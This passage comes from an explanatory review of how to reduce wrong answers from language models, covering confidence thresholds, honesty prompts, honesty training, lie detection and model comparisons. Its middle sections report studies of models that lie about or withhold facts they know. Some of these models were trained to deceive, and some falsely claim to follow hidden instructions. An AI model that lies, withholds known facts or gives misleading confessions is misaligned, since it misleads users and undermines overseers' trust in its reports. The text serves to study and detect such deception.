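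The same training worked better on Qwen2.5 7B than on OLMo 3. At the unseen threshold of 0.75, Qwen's score rose from −0.054 to 0.088. The difference probably comes from the training data. At a threshold of 0.9, answering was the target in only 3.3% of OLMo 3's examples, compared with 29% of Qwen's, so OLMo 3 may have learned to abstain whenever the threshold was high. The Qwen result comes from one training run and 500 questions, so the exact size of the improvement is uncertain.

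Moon's result is therefore evidence against only one training recipe. RLEC followed unseen thresholds much more consistently. Moon also cites earlier work in which models that were each trained for one fixed penalty did better than an outside threshold when the penalty was high.

### Honesty prompts and honesty training

An outside threshold filters out answers that are probably wrong, but it doesn't make a model say what it knows. The main options for that are prompting and training.

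*Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński et al., 2026) compares the two on Chinese open models trained to censor political topics. Qwen3 models often state falsehoods when asked about the Tiananmen Square protests or the treatment of Uyghurs, but they sometimes answer correctly, so they evidently know facts that they usually withhold. The researchers had GPT-5.2 generate 960 questions on censored topics, kept 100 that Qwen3 32B answered inaccurately, and used 90 of those for the final test. They collected over 1,500 facts that good answers to those 90 should contain.

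The best system prompt tested for the larger model began, "Be completely honest. Never lie, mislead, or withhold factual information." The training used conversations in which a model is honest despite a prompt encouraging deception, or admits to an earlier deception. None of them concerned the censored topics.

Almost every method helped to some extent. Honesty training was among the most reliable, as were placing 16 answered questions before the real one and having the model continue a text outside the chat format, but the system prompt was not. With Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, ten replies to each question revealed 26% of the facts on average without any intervention and 73% after honesty training. These figures don't show how much honesty training improves on the honesty prompt. Since the training data contained none of the facts, the model must have known them already.

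Part of the improvement may have little to do with honesty. Training on Alpaca, an ordinary collection of chat examples, also made the model more truthful, and so did filling the transcript with random chat questions. Any such material may weaken the model's habit of censoring. However, training on Alpaca's questions with replies written by a DeepSeek model made the tested model less honest. Honesty data worked better than the original Alpaca data, but no method removed all falsehoods.

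Casademunt and colleagues also tested three much larger open models, including DeepSeek-R1. Putting earlier questions and answers in the prompt made these models far more truthful. The researchers did not train them, so the study doesn't show whether training would have worked better than a good prompt at that size.

Anthropic's 2025 paper *Evaluating Honesty and Lie Detection in AI Models* tested models that state things they believe to be false, including some deliberately trained to lie. According to its summary, general honesty training raised the share of honest replies from 27% to 65%. When researchers separately asked the models whether a statement was a lie, the models' answers had an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.88.

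Tests on models made dishonest on purpose can overstate such gains. *brittle model organisms obstructs deception elicitation work* describes models that follow a secret instruction they are supposed to hide. After being trained to report their own behaviour, these models often stopped following the instruction but still said they followed it. A test that counts every admission as honest would reward these false confessions. Cooney, Africa and Irving add in *Did you lie?* that many models trained to lie don't verifiably believe the opposite of what they say, so correcting them may not make them more honest. The censored models avoid some of these problems because their dishonesty came from ordinary development.

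A deployer could also check for lies from outside, much as software checks confidence. In August 2026, Anthropic reported on open models trained to recognize their own lies. Training raised AUROC from 0.60 to 0.95 on familiar kinds of lie, but on new kinds it was only between about 0.70 and 0.75. Larger models that were only prompted often did better. For detecting lies, using a stronger model may be a better choice than training a weaker one, particularly when nobody knows what kind of lie to expect.

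### How much models differ under one prompt

Most deployers choose between finished models, not training methods. AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge by the firm Artificial Analysis, shows how much that choice can matter. The firm takes the questions a model didn't answer correctly and counts how often it gave a wrong answer instead of abstaining. The rate for GPT-6.2 Astra comes from the firm's *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...* (November 2026), and the other three come from its *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...* (October 2026):

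| Model | Effort setting | Wrong answers instead of abstentions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Maximum | 59% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Maximum | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | High | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | | 4% |

The models answered under the same test prompt, so differences in instructions can't explain the range. Training is a plausible explanation, since developers can reward or discourage abstention. But these models also differ in size, knowledge and reasoning effort, and one company's "maximum" effort may not match another's. Results from Moon and from Zong and colleagues also show that the same wording can affect two models very differently. Testing one model before and after a developer trained it to abstain, with everything else unchanged, would provide stronger evidence.

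A low rate is also not enough to choose a model, so a deployer should look at the share of right answers as well. A model that declined every question would score 0%. A model with 50 right answers, 2 wrong ones and 48 abstentions per hundred questions scores 4%, and so does one with 5 right, 4 wrong and 91 abstentions.

### Comparing the options

The options work well together. A prompt can ask for the confidence figure, training can make the figure more informative, and software can compare it with the threshold. A deployer with only a few hundred graded answers can start with the prompt and the outside threshold, and consider training if the confidence figures don't separate right answers from wrong ones.

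| | Prompt | Outside threshold | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access needed | Text only | Text for a stated confidence, token probabilities for P(True) | The model's weights or a provider's fine-tuning service |
| Labelled data | None to write it, a few hundred questions to test it | About 200 questions or more for each task | None for faithful hedging, about 1,000 graded answers for a trained rating, often many thousands for reinforcement learning |
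| Cost | A few more words in each request | Often one more query per answer | Hours to days of GPU time, repeated for each new model |
| Transfer to new topics | Hard to predict | Poor, especially from easy questions to hard ones | Better for ranking answers than for the level of confidence |
| Typical failure | The model abstains more or less often but ignores the stated number | The software passes on too many errors because the questions have become harder | The model learns a narrow habit that a small change in wording can undo |
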